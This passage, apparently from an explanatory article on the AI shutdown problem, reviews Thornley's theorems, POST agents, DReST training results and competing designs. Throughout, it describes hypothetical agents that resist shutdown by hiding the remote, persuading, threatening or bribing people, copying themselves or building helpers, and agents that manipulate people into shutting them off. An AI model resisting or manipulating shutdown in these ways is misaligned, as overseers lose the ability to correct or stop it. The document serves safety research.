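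At the next step, either someone presses the button and the agent shuts down at once, or nobody does and it carries on. The agent's choice affects only the probabilities of these two results. The agent therefore loses nothing by hiding the remote, although in the 2015 version of the example doing so wasted time. The model also assumes that the agent obeys the button, so the only remaining problem is what it does before anyone presses it.

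### First Theorem: from preference to action

The theorem has six conditions:

1. **Option Set Independence.** The agent's ranking of two lotteries doesn't depend on what else is available. If it prefers tea to coffee, it still does when someone offers juice as well.
2. **Backward Induction.** The agent thinks at least one step ahead. It predicts what it would choose or get at the next step, and uses those predictions to work out what each of its present actions leads to.
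3. **Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation.** If two trajectories differ only in whether the agent chose Leave, Prevent or Cause, the agent is indifferent between them. It may still care a great deal about whether anyone presses the button.
4. **Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries.** If the agent is indifferent between two things, it doesn't mind when probability moves from one to the other. For example, a 10% chance of tea and a 40% chance of coffee would be as good to it as a 30% chance of tea and a 20% chance of coffee, if it likes them equally and the rest of the lottery stays the same.
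5. **Transitivity.** If the agent ranks *X* at least as high as *Y*, and *Y* at least as high as *Z*, it ranks *X* at least as high as *Z*.
6. **Better Chances.** The agent prefers *X* to *Y* exactly when it prefers a higher chance of getting *X* rather than *Y* to a lower one.

Suppose an agent meets all six conditions and is in a shutdown-influencing state. If it prefers what it expects with the button unpressed to what it expects with the button pressed, it reliably chooses Prevent. If it has the opposite preference, it reliably chooses Cause.

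The household robot shows how the proof works. Let *U* be what it expects if nobody presses the button, which is that it finishes the errand, and let *P* be shutdown. By Backward Induction, the robot treats its actions as these lotteries:

| Action | Chance of *P* | Chance of *U* |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the remote (Prevent) | 25% | 75% |
| Do nothing (Leave) | 50% | 50% |
| Break the vase (Cause) | 75% | 25% |

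The three versions of *U* differ slightly because a trajectory includes the robot's past actions, and in one version it has hidden the remote. By the third and fourth conditions, the robot is indifferent among the three versions of *U* and among the three versions of *P*. By Transitivity, if it prefers *U* to *P* after one action, it does so after all of them. It is then choosing among 75%, 50% and 25% chances of finishing the errand, and by Better Chances it prefers 75%. Option Set Independence lets these pairwise comparisons of lotteries determine a choice among three actions. Thornley assumes that an agent never takes an action when it strictly prefers another, so the robot always hides the remote.

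The strength of the preference makes no difference. The robot would hide the remote even if that lowered the chance of a press only from 50% to 49.9%, because hiding it has no downside for the robot. But the result depends on the strict form of Better Chances. Thorstad gives a weaker version, in which a higher chance of something better only has to be at least as good as a lower one. A robot that met only the weaker condition might prefer finishing its errand to shutdown and still be indifferent between a 75% and a 50% chance of finishing it. It might then leave the remote where it was.

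The theorem does not apply to a robot with no preference between *U* and *P*. Better Chances is an "if and only if" condition, so that robot has no preference among the three actions either. It has no reason to hide the remote, but it also has no reason to avoid hiding it unless doing so has some drawback.

### Second Theorem: why a useful agent will usually have a preference

An agent might therefore be safe if it never had a preference about the button. The Second Theorem shows that this is hard to arrange if the agent satisfies Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness. The First Theorem also uses the first two conditions, and Completeness rules out preferential gaps.

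Suppose such an agent lacks a preference between *X* and *Y*. Without gaps in its preferences, it must be indifferent between them. By Transitivity, anything it ranks above one it also ranks above the other, and anything it ranks below one it also ranks below the other. So if either option changes in a way the agent considers even slightly better or worse, the agent will prefer one option to the other.

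Thornley's example is an agent that discovers facts. In a short trajectory, someone presses the button early, and in a long one the agent runs for longer. Either way it finds between 0 and 5 facts. To be useful, the agent should prefer more facts to fewer, at least between trajectories of the same length. The 6 short trajectories and 6 long ones form 36 pairs of one short and one long.

Suppose the agent is indifferent between finding 3 facts in a short trajectory and 2 in a long one. It must then prefer a long trajectory with 3 facts to the short one with 3, and the short one with 3 to a long one with 1. The agent can be indifferent between any given short trajectory and at most one long one, so it can lack a preference in at most 6 of the 36 short-long pairs. In the other 30 or more, it prefers either the early shutdown or the late one.

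An agent that cares only about the number of facts reaches that maximum. It is indifferent in the 6 pairs where both trajectories have the same number of facts, and it prefers the long trajectory in 15 pairs and the short one in 15. If the agent also values a longer trajectory as much as two extra facts, it is indifferent in only 4 pairs and prefers the long trajectory in 26.

The proportion shrinks as the agent makes finer distinctions. With 100 possible results instead of 6, there are 10,000 pairs, and the agent can lack a preference in at most 100 of them, or 1%. This is the trade-off between discrimination and shutdownability. Developers could build an agent that hardly distinguishes between good and bad results, but Thornley thinks such an agent would be much less useful.

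He calls the example "unduly precise", because a useful agent needn't have such a tidy ranking and only has to generally prefer more facts. The conclusion is then also approximate. An agent with many preferences between trajectories of the same length will also have many between trajectories of different lengths. Together with the First Theorem, this suggests that discriminating agents will often interfere with the button, since this will often move probability from a trajectory they like less to one they like more.

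A count of pairs can include pairs the agent will never face. When the agent that cares only about the number of facts considers its button, the short and long trajectories have the same past, so any facts it has already found count in both. Staying on can only add to them. The agent will therefore never want the button pressed, and it will want to prevent a press whenever it expects to find even one more fact. It does prefer the short trajectory in 15 pairs, but it can never act on those preferences. An agent that could lose something by staying on, for example by publishing errors that counted against it, might sometimes want the button pressed.

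### Third Theorem: patience and the price of staying on

In practice, interfering with a button takes time, energy or computing power that the agent could have spent on its goals. Thornley calls these *resource-preserving reasons* for leaving the button alone. In the 2015 example, the robot left the button alone for such reasons when the reward for shutting down was close enough to the value of the errand. The Third Theorem suggests that these reasons won't generally prevent interference, at least for agents patient enough to be useful.

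The theorem replaces the single choice with a series of steps and assigns each step a utility, a number that measures how far the agent achieves its goals at that step. For the fact-finding agent, the utility is the number of facts it finds. The list ⟨6, 2, shutdown⟩ means that it finds 6 facts at the first step and 2 at the second, and someone presses the button at the third. A condition called *Pareto Indifference* says that the agent is indifferent between two trajectories if they have the same utilities at every step and the same moment of shutdown, so such a list contains everything the agent cares about.

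A perfectly patient agent doesn't care about the order in which it receives utilities. A useful agent can be less patient, but it must sometimes accept less utility now for more later. Each action starts a new step, so a step may be very short. Thornley says an agent that cared only about the next step would seem to us "to be flailing wildly".

To define patience, take a trajectory with utility *i* at an earlier step and *j* at a later one. The agent is patient about a trade of size *e* if it has two preferences:

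- It prefers ⟨*i* − *e*, *j* + *ke*⟩ to ⟨*i*, *j*⟩, so it would give up *e* now to gain *ke* later.
- It prefers ⟨*i*, *j*⟩ to ⟨*i* + *e*, *j* − *le*⟩, so it would turn down an extra *e* now if that cost it *le* later.

The numbers *k* and *l* define the trade, and a more patient agent accepts smaller values of both. The trajectories may include other steps before, between and after these two, as long as those steps are the same in all the trajectories the agent compares.

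Now suppose the agent also meets Option Set Independence, Pareto Indifference, Completeness and Transitivity. For every trade about which it is patient, at least one of the following is true:

- It prefers ⟨*i* − *e*, *j* + *ke*⟩ to ⟨*i*, shutdown⟩, so it would give up *e* to prevent a shutdown.
- It prefers ⟨*i*, shutdown⟩ to ⟨*i* + *e*, *j* − *le*⟩, so it would give up *e* to bring one about.

By Completeness, the agent either prefers one of ⟨*i*, *j*⟩ (carrying on) and ⟨*i*, shutdown⟩ or is indifferent between them. If it prefers to carry on, it likes ⟨*i* − *e*, *j* + *ke*⟩ even more, so by Transitivity it prefers that to ⟨*i*, shutdown⟩. If it prefers shutdown, the same reasoning shows that it prefers ⟨*i*, shutdown⟩ to ⟨*i* + *e*, *j* − *le*⟩. If it is indifferent, both results follow. Indifference between these two trajectories therefore gives no protection, because the agent will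 still give up *e* to stay on when its future is slightly better, or to be shut down when its future is slightly worse.

In his numerical example, Thornley supposes that the fact-finding agent doesn't care about an extra step in which it finds nothing, so ⟨50, 0, shutdown⟩ is as good to it as ⟨50, shutdown⟩. To be even minimally useful, the agent should prefer finding 101 facts at the second step to finding 50 at the first. It therefore prefers ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ to ⟨50, 0, shutdown⟩ and, by Transitivity, to ⟨50, shutdown⟩. This means it would use everything it could have used to find 50 facts to prevent a shutdown at the second step, so that it could find 101 facts instead.

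For this agent, preventing a shutdown is just another investment. Suppose it counts a fact found one step later as some fraction of a fact found now. That fraction determines how many facts it will give up now in order to find 101 at the next step, whether the effort goes into better equipment or into blocking the button:

| Weight on a fact found one step later | Most facts the agent would give up now for 101 at the next step |
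|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 90 |
| 1 (perfectly patient) | 100 |

Developers can make the agent less willing to give up facts in order to interfere by lowering the weight, for example by giving smaller rewards in training for facts that it finds later. Thornley considers this approach promising, but the drawback is that an agent with a weight of 0.1 would refuse to give up 11 facts now for 101 at the next step, even if nobody were going near its button. He says the key question is whether people can ensure that interfering requires the agent to give up more than it is willing to. A lock that took 95 facts' worth of effort to break would stop an agent with a weight of 0.9 in this example, but not if the agent expected to find 200 facts at the next step.

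An agent can also give up immediate utility to be shut down. Suppose it loses utility for errors and faces a trajectory worth 10 now and −20 at the next step. It prefers to stop after the first step. Suppose it would also turn down an extra 5 now if taking it would lower the next step to −30. Then it prefers 10 followed by shutdown to 15 followed by −30, so it gives up 5 now to get the button pressed.

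These comparisons all involve trajectories the agent is certain of. If blocking the button only lowered the chance of a press from 50% to 25%, an agent that maximised expected utility with a weight of 0.9 would give up at most 22 facts, not 90. The theorem also covers only the trades an agent is patient about. Thornley plausibly argues that a useful agent will be patient about many of them, but this argument is based on what people want agents to do and isn't part of the proof.

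### How the results extend those of 2015

The theorems of Soares and colleagues apply to agents that maximise expected utility, while Thornley's cover a wider class. Any agent that maximises the expected value of a fixed utility function meets Option Set Independence, Transitivity, Completeness, Better Chances and the condition about shifting probability. But Thornley's First Theorem doesn't require Completeness, so it also applies to agents with preferential gaps if they have a preference about whether the shutdown button is pressed.

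The newer theorems also connect incentives to behaviour. Other considerations might outweigh an agent's incentive to hide the remote, but an agent that meets the conditions of the First Theorem does hide it. The 2015 theorems show that a fixed reward for shutting down can be too high or too low, and the Second Theorem explains why designers will rarely get it exactly right. If the reward matches an errand in which the robot throws out one box, it will be too low for an errand with two boxes, as long as the robot cares about the difference.

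Designers can learn less about the size of the problem from Thornley's results than from the 2015 model. That model gives a range of rewards for which the robot leaves the button alone, given what it would lose by interfering. The First and Second Theorems give only the direction of an agent's preference, so designers can't use them to work out how hard the agent would try to act on it.

### Why "impossibility theorem" is a loose label

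Thornley proves that agents with certain properties have certain preferences or take certain actions, and he argues separately that useful agents are likely to have most of those properties. This falls short of an impossibility theorem, which Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, describe as a demonstration that a problem can't be solved as described in the claim. In his subtitle, Thornley calls the shutdown problem an "AI engineering puzzle", and he expects it to have a solution. In a later paper, Thornley (2025) summarizes his own work and that of Soares and colleagues by saying that, under innocuous-seeming conditions, agents will "rarely" lack a preference about when they shut down.

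*An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* shows that no agent can robustly and coherently meet two conditions. The first is a weak form of indifference to an event such as shutdown. The second is that the agent must bet sanely when its options don't change the probability of that event. The utility-indifferent agent that stakes its owner's savings against a penny illustrates the conflict. Its bet has no effect on whether anyone presses the button, so the second condition applies and the agent violates it.

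*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* contains a "no-go" proposition for agents that maximise the discounted sum of a single reward. No such reward can satisfy all five desiderata from 2015 across a broad class of environments. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes a robot for which the value of following a shutdown instruction is added to the value of its task. This robot can't be both shutdownable and useful unless its preference about shutting down depends on what the human has told it to do.

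Even these stricter results apply only to agents of a specified kind. The first paper proposes several separate rewards, with safety ranked above the task, and the second proposes giving the shutdown instruction absolute priority. A proof that one design fails is a reason to look at others, and Thornley wants people to use his theorems this way.

He also thinks that if developers are only 60% sure that an agent breaks at least one of the conditions, they can be at most 60% sure that it won't interfere with its button. This needs a further assumption. An agent could meet every condition and still leave the button alone if it never faced a situation in which it had a preference about whether the button was pressed and could act on it without giving up too much. The Second and Third Theorems make this unlikely for a useful agent, but they don't rule it out.

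### Going through the conditions

For each condition, Thornley asks whether developers could train a useful agent to violate it, and whether violating it would help keep the agent shutdownable. After what he calls a "cursory" look, he finds no condition for which both answers are clearly yes.

| Condition | Where it is used | Thornley's view of breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | All three theorems | Some promise, but the known example has other failures |
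| Transitivity | All three theorems | Perhaps feasible, but hard to see how it would help |
| Backward Induction | First Theorem | The agent wouldn't think even one step ahead, so it would hardly be useful |
| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | First Theorem | Perhaps feasible, but hard to see how it would help |
| Better Chances | First Theorem | The agent couldn't make minimally sensible choices under uncertainty |
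| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | First Theorem | The natural candidate, but it gives no real assurance |
| Completeness | Second and Third Theorems | Worth exploring |
| Pareto Indifference | Third Theorem | No separate view |
| Patience | Third Theorem | Promising, but the agent becomes less useful |

Thorstad notes that some writers deny that rationality requires several of these conditions, among them Ken Binmore on Backward Induction, Larry Temkin on Transitivity and Amartya Sen on the independence of options. He doesn't press those objections himself, and they wouldn't settle the matter for an engineer, because a reasonable agent might have intransitive preferences about cakes and still resist shutdown. A violation helps the engineer only if it affects what the agent does about the shutdown button.

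Armstrong's correcting term does affect this, by breaking Option Set Independence. Roughly, it makes shutdown worth whatever the agent could otherwise have achieved. If the only alternative is an errand worth 3, shutdown is also worth 3, and the agent is indifferent. If an errand worth 5 becomes available, the value of shutdown rises to 5, so the agent prefers shutdown to the errand worth 3, although neither option itself has changed. Thornley sees some promise in the correction but points to the failures that Soares and colleagues found.

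### Training an aversion to manipulating the button

The most obvious way to avoid the theorem's conclusion is to train the agent to dislike interfering with its button, which would violate Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation. Thornley calls such a dislike a *terminal reason* to leave the button alone. The agent would mind the interference itself, so it wouldn't have to calculate whether interfering was worth the effort. Thorstad argues that an agent that cares about people's wishes would violate the indifference condition anyway once someone had asked it to shut down.

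Thornley first questions whether a trained aversion would be general enough. Developers might put the agent in an environment where it can block a person's way to the button, and give it a lower reward whenever it does. After enough rounds, it always lets the person through. But a capable agent could prevent a press in many other ways. It could hide behaviour that people would object to, talk them out of pressing the button, threaten or bribe them, get another agent to block the way, set up a decoy button, or make copies of itself that ignore the real button.

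Developers could train against each of these methods and still not know whether the agent had learned to avoid interference in general or only the specific methods it was trained against. In 2024, when the paper came out, Thornley thought that nobody understood AI systems well enough to tell. He considers the second outcome a real possibility because there seems to be no simple formula for what counts as manipulating a button. An agent that had learned to avoid only specific methods could look for others, and the Third Theorem suggests that a patient agent would be willing to sacrifice a good deal to find one.

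He also doubts that the aversion would be strong enough. Suppose training gives the fact-finding agent an aversion that outweighs the loss of up to 150 facts. If shutdown in training never means losing more than 101 facts, the agent always leaves the button alone. After its release, it finds a way to discover 10,000 facts, provided that nobody shuts it down first. The same aversion is now too weak to keep it from interfering with the button, and the developers would have seen no sign of this in training.

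Thornley's two doubts are reasons developers couldn't be sure an aversion would work, not proof that it would fail, and he allows that it might be part of a solution. Developers would face some uncertainty with almost anything they tried to train into an agent, including a violation of some other condition. If he is right, the aversion is a worse prospect because the agent has to learn such a complicated concept. It would be easier to trust a condition on preferences that developers could state in one line and test without listing every possible trick.

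Completeness may be a better condition to relax. An agent with preferential gaps could prefer more facts to fewer when trajectories are the same length, yet have no preference between the short and long trajectories in any of the 36 pairs. When Thornley published the theorems, he was already working on a proposal to train such agents.

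## Designs that give up one of the theorems' conditions

In a 2024 forum post, Thornley described the shutdown problem as a search for preferences that would keep an agent both shutdownable and useful, and he proposed making those preferences incomplete. Other researchers have changed a different part of the set-up, either by letting the agent prefer being switched off or by ranking obedience above its task.

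### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley 2025) proposes agents with Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory's length is the number of steps before shutdown. A POST agent has preferences between many trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths. The fact-finding agent would prefer 5 facts to 3 in trajectories of equal length, but would have no preference between 5 facts in a short trajectory and none in a long one.

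An agent here prefers an option if it reliably chooses it, and lacks a preference between two options if it sometimes chooses each. A POST agent choosing among trajectories picks a length at random and then takes the best trajectory of that length.

The household robot example shows why a preferential gap works better than indifference. Suppose the robot clears one box of papers, worth 1, and there is then a 50% chance that its owner presses the button. If she doesn't, the robot goes on to a second job. As before, the robot can hide the remote, which lowers the chance of a press to 25%, or break a vase, which raises it to 75%. Either trick lowers the value of the first job to 0.9. The designers have added a fixed reward of 1 for shutting down, which makes the robot indifferent about the button if the second job is also worth 1.

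| Value of the second job | Leave the button alone | Hide the remote | Break the vase | Indifferent robot's choice | POST robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.90 | 1.90 | Leave it alone | Leave it alone |
| 2 | 2.50 | 2.65 | 2.15 | Hide the remote | Leave it alone |
| 0 | 1.50 | 1.15 | 1.65 | Break the vase | Leave it alone |

The first robot leaves the button alone only while the second job is worth between 0.6 and 1.4. Outside that range, it will accept a loss to prevent or cause a press. The POST robot needs no reward for shutting down, and it compares only trajectories of the same length. Trying to prevent or cause a press leaves it 0.1 worse off whether or not its owner presses the button, and making the second job more valuable doesn't change this.

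The argument also assumes that an agent with no preference among several outcomes won't give anything up to make one of them more likely. Thornley expects competent agents to meet this condition. He imagines an ice cream shop where a spin of a wheel decides your flavour. If you have no preference among the flavours, you won't give the seller a dollar to bias the wheel. Together with POST and a few weaker conditions, this assumption implies *Neutrality*, meaning the agent never gives anything up to shift probability between trajectory lengths.

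Resisting shutdown nearly always requires the agent to give up something, so a neutral agent will nearly always leave its shutdown button alone. It won't make even a small sacrifice to interfere with the button, unlike the patient agents of the Third Theorem.

Thornley argues that, outside simple environments, a POST agent need not choose at random whether to resist shutdown. Resisting makes a longer trajectory more likely, but no action settles the length for certain. Resisting might leave a 1% chance of an early shutdown and cooperating a 99% chance, so both lengths remain possible either way. An agent that gave some length zero probability could never revise that judgement, whatever the evidence, and it might accept ruinous bets against that length. He therefore expects a competent agent to give every length some probability whichever action it takes, which lets it compare its options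 length by length.

### Where neutrality runs out

Neutrality doesn't rule out resisting shutdown when doing so requires no sacrifice. Thornley's example is an agent that cares only about paperclips and builds its factory on top of the shutdown button because that is the most convenient site. He suggests providing several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by accident.

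In a harder case, the agent treats its survival as evidence of its power. Allowing shutdown yields 1 paperclip in a short trajectory and 3 in a long one. Resisting yields none in a short trajectory and 10 in a long one, because successful resistance would show that the agent was powerful enough to make 10. Resisting is worse in the short trajectory and better in the long one, so Neutrality doesn't settle the choice. Thornley expects such an agent to put very little effort into resisting, since surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power. In his example, the feeble attempt raises the agent's chance of survival by only 0.01 percentage points.

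Helpers are another gap in the protection. A comment published with *Towards shutdownable agents*, a report on the training experiments, concedes that POST alone doesn't rule them out, because an agent would build helpers if doing so looked good enough at every length. Thornley points out that the easiest helper to make is an exact copy, which would also be neutral. To make a capable helper that wasn't neutral, the agent would probably have to train one and would then face an alignment problem of its own.

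Neutrality also leaves many ordinary decisions open, so Thornley derives a stronger condition, *Neutrality+*. Under this condition, the agent adds up an action's expected utilities at each possible trajectory length, ignoring how likely each length is. Suppose a robot can put $1 into its owner's account now, or nothing now and $3 at the next step, and it may be shut down before that step. Adding the short and long trajectories, the first option scores 1 + 1 = 2 and the second scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the robot waits for the $3. This answers the worry that a neutral agent could never plan ahead. But the robot would also wait if early shutdown were 99% likely, when waiting would earn 3 cents on average instead of a dollar.

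Unlike the utility-indifferent agent, this robot wouldn't risk its owner's savings to win a penny by betting that nobody will press the button, because it gives the short trajectory as much weight as the long one. However, fixed weights let earlier designs "manage the news" by influencing when the button was pressed, and this robot seems to have the same problem. Suppose a bet wins 10 one time in ten and otherwise loses 2, for an average loss of 0.8. If the robot can arrange for someone to press its button whenever it loses, its short trajectories contain the losses and its long ones the wins. With equal weights, the bet scores −2 + 10 = 8, so the robot takes it. Thornley's replies about evidence of power concern agents that resist shutdown, and they don't obviously cover an agent that arranges its own.

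### Training agents to be neutral

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, tried out a reward designed to produce POST, which they call Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST). The agent runs through the same small environment many times, without remembering which trajectory lengths it chose before. It earns less for a length that it has already chosen often. In run number *i*, collecting a coin of value *c* earns

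λ^(*a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*.

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, *a* is the number of earlier runs in which the agent chose this length, *k* is the number of lengths available, and *m* is the most the agent could collect at this length. Because of the division by *m*, an agent that does as well as it can gets no more reward from a long run than from a short one.

Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the short one in its first run. In the second run, choosing short again multiplies its reward by about 0.95, while choosing long multiplies it by about 1.05. The agent would benefit from alternating, but it can't remember which length it chose last time. Its best policy is to choose each length half of the time and then collect as much as it can. The designers proved that every optimal policy for this reward does both.

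The environments are gridworlds, which are small grids of squares with walls, coins and a button that delays shutdown. In one of them, the agent has two steps and can reach a coin worth 2. If it steps on the button, it gets a third step and can reach a coin worth 4. The researchers measure two things:

- **Neutrality** is the Shannon entropy of the agent's choice of length, a standard measure of randomness. With two lengths, it is 1 if the agent chooses each half of the time and 0 if it always chooses the same one.
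- **Usefulness** is the share of the available coin value that the agent collects, given the length it chose. Taking the coin worth 2 in a short run counts as a perfect score, and so does taking the coin worth 4 in a long one.

In the first experiments, each agent learned to navigate only a single gridworld. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained neural networks on 976 gridworlds and tested them on 200 whose designs they had never met. They used two standard learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, and compared DReST with an ordinary reward equal to the value of the coins:

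| Algorithm and reward | Usefulness in new gridworlds | Neutrality in new gridworlds |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.742 | 0.769 |

The agents with the ordinary reward were more useful in the gridworlds they had trained on but less useful in new ones. This surprised Cullen and colleagues, who suspect that choosing at random keeps an agent from fitting its training examples too closely. The neutrality scores are well short of perfect. An agent that chose one of two lengths 79% of the time would score about 0.75.

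A later version of *Towards shutdownable agents* reports fine-tuning two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 multiple-choice prompts. Each prompt offered a good and a bad short trajectory and a good and a bad long one. Before training, Qwen gave the long trajectories a probability of 99.5% and Llama gave them 79%. Afterwards, both gave them close to 50% on new kinds of task, and both almost always avoided the bad options.

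One test gave the models a kind of choice that didn't appear in training. They could accept a lower score at each trajectory length to make a longer trajectory more likely. This raised the expected score, so an agent that maximised its expected score would accept the trade and a neutral one would not.

| Model | Average probability of paying, before and after | Share of prompts where paying was the likeliest answer, before and after |
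|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62% → 30% | 59% → 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 42% → 23% | 53% → 0% |

This supports Thornley's prediction that training for POST also encourages Neutrality. But a neutral agent would never give up score to influence shutdown, and these models still gave that option a probability of 23% to 30%. In control tests, Qwen behaved roughly as the theory predicts. It favoured influencing shutdown when that raised the score at every length, and was close to indifferent when doing so had no effect on the score. Llama became reluctant to influence shutdown even when that would have raised its score at every length, so it may have learned something cruder than Neutrality. The tests also used multiple-choice questions rather than long tasks, and the team plans to test agents in more realistic environments.

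### Thorstad's safety tax

Thorstad argues that this kind of training imposes a safety tax, meaning that designers sacrifice some of the agent's performance for safety. He compares a neutral agent to someone who reasons that, whether or not he goes to jail for not paying his taxes, he would rather have kept the money. The reasoning fails because paying makes jail less likely. A neutral agent likewise does its best for each length of time it might last, but ignores that it could do more good by lasting longer.

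In the gridworld with coins worth 2 and 4, an ordinary agent collects 4 every time, while a perfectly neutral one averages 3. If the second coin were worth 100, the ordinary agent would collect 100 and the neutral one would average 51. Both agents would have a perfect Usefulness score, because Usefulness doesn't include what an agent could have gained by choosing another length. Thorstad points out that designers of gridworlds can make the neutral agent's loss as large as they like.

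Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the expected number of coins collected would be closer to what people ordinarily mean by usefulness. They avoid that measure because an agent could do well on it only by preferring longer trajectories, and an agent with that preference might resist shutdown. They rely on Thornley's argument that neutral agents can still be useful in the ordinary sense, and they plan to test that argument.

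Thornley also discusses the reasoning that Thorstad compares to tax-dodging, using a similar case about paying someone to protect your car. Refusing to pay is a mistake because you would rather keep your windscreen than keep the money. A POST agent has no preference between a long trajectory and a short one, so the same reasoning isn't a mistake by its own standards.

That reply answers the charge that the agent is irrational, but Thorstad's complaint is about what people lose. Their loss depends on how often an agent must keep itself running to do useful work. If a flat battery counts as a shutdown, the neutral household robot won't spend even a minute plugging itself in to avoid one. Its owner loses little from this if she keeps it charged herself. Thorstad thinks designers should establish how likely dangerous resistance is before they accept such losses.

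### Can a trader exploit the gaps?

Economists and AI researchers have long used stories about exploitation to argue for orderly preferences, as Omohundro did with his circular traveller. A similar story applies to preferences with gaps. Suppose the fact-finding agent starts with a short trajectory with 3 facts. A trader offers to swap it for a long trajectory with 3 facts. The agent has no preference between the two, so it may accept. The trader then offers a short trajectory with 2 facts, and the agent may accept that too. By its own ranking, it now has something worse than it started with, even though neither trade went against its preferences.

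Thornley and the philosopher Sami Petersen replied to arguments of this kind in 2023. They argued that an agent can follow a rule to never settle for anything worse than an option it has already turned down. An agent following this rule could still take the first trade but would refuse the second. The agent must remember its earlier options to follow the rule. DReST only withholds the agent's record of the lengths it chose in previous runs, so it need not conflict with the rule.

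Neutrality+ offers another possible answer to the exploitation argument. If every option leaves both lengths possible, the agent ranks the options by adding up their scores for the two lengths. The second trade lowers the score for the short trajectory without raising the score for the long one, so the agent refuses it even without the rule. The exploitation argument seems to me to threaten an agent in a toy environment more than one in the wider world. A robot that occasionally loses a fact to a trader would also be a much smaller problem for its builder than one that hides its remote.

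### An agent that wants to be switched off

Goldstein and Robinson's *Shutdown-Seeking AI* (2025) proposes an agent whose only final goal is to be shut down and which does useful work as a means to that end. Because the agent tries to get its shutdown button pressed, the design gives up the ban on causing a press. That ban is part of how the shutdown problem is stated, not a condition of the theorems.

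Martin, Everitt and Hutter described a simpler agent of this kind in 2016. According to *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024), its rewards are negative everywhere except in the shutdown state, where they are zero. Such an agent shuts down as soon as it can, which makes it fairly safe but not very useful.

A shutdown-seeking agent will do useful work only if people keep shutdown out of its reach until the work is done. The household robot might clear the boxes because its owner has promised to switch it off afterwards. Goldstein and Robinson think this arrangement has a safety benefit, because an agent that becomes capable enough to get round the restriction will shut itself down, which warns its makers.

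The worry that the agent will manipulate people into pressing the button goes back to Soares and colleagues. If clearing the boxes takes an hour and frightening the owner takes a minute, a robot whose goal is to be shut down soon will frighten her. She could remove the motive by agreeing to switch it off whenever it asked, but then it would never clear any boxes. The agent is useful because it has to work before it is shut down, but that delay also gives it a reason to look for a quicker way. Goldstein and Robinson argue that their proposal can overcome this problem. Even at best, the agent's makers would have to ensure that honest work is always the quickest or surest route to shutdown, which gets harder as the agent gets better at alarming people.

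### Ranking safety above the task

Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, keeps complete preferences and changes what the agent values. His no-go proposition in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, that no single reward can meet all five desiderata, depends on environments with three features:

- Shutting down pays 0 from then on.
- A tampering action replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any ordinary reward.
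- Some states that people regard as catastrophic pay the agent a positive reward.

An agent in such an environment can get more reward by continuing through a catastrophe than by shutting down, and a patient agent can get still more by tampering. This result depends largely on the assumptions, which rule out a reward that ranks shutdown above catastrophe. Still, designers who write a reward for an ordinary task could easily produce one that fits those assumptions.

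Nayebi replaces the single reward with five objectives, in order of priority:

1. **Deference.** The agent gets +1 for waiting for the human's decision and −1 for acting at once or switching itself off.
2. **Access to the switch.** It loses utility if its action changes the expected chance that the off switch works.
3. **Truthfulness.** It gets +1 if everything it tells the human is true and −1 otherwise.
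4. **Low impact.** It loses utility for actions that change how well it could pursue a range of other goals, which discourages irreversible steps.
5. **The task.** It gets the ordinary utility of the result, up to a fixed limit.

The agent adds up its scores on these objectives, with weights far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for a failure higher on the list. For the box of papers, where the task is worth between −8 and 4, the weights could be 100, 40, 30, 20 and 1. On the first objective, waiting for the owner then scores 200 more than acting at once, and the other objectives can offset less than 100 of that. The robot therefore asks her even if she is wrong nearly half of the time and it is 99.9% sure that the papers are rubbish.

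Nayebi proves that in a one-round off-switch game the best policy always waits, keeps the switch working, tells the truth and avoids irreversible steps, and otherwise pursues the task. This holds regardless of who knows what and how often the human errs, so deference no longer depends on the robot's uncertainty. But the robot also defers to people it shouldn't, so the self-driving car from the off-switch game would wait for the toddler's decision.

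This design gives up the shutdown theorems' condition of Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, since the agent cares whether it has interfered with the switch. It also caps the value of the task, so a chance to find 10,000 facts can't outweigh the agent's aversion to interfering the way it did in Thornley's example. The design still adds its five parts into a single number, so it seems to escape the no-go proposition because of what it rewards, not because it has separate parts.

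Thornley's other doubt, whether a trained aversion would be general enough, still applies, because the agent has to learn from examples what counts as access to the switch or as low impact. Nayebi shows that if the agent learns each objective with a small enough error and plans nearly optimally, the probability of a violation stays small, even over many steps and when the agent creates new agents. He describes the remaining difficulty as the ordinary machine-learning problem of covering enough cases and generalising from them. He also proves that no procedure can decide, for every agent an attacker might have modified, whether it will ever violate corrigibility, although people can check this over a limited period.

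### Uncertainty, gaps and absolute priority in one model

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, which Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon released in December 2025, combines ideas from both traditions. Its robot, as in assistance games, aims only to satisfy human preferences, is unsure what they are and learns about them from human behaviour. The paper also adopts Thornley's three-part shutdown problem and his conclusion that agents with ordinary preferences are hard to keep both shutdownable and useful.

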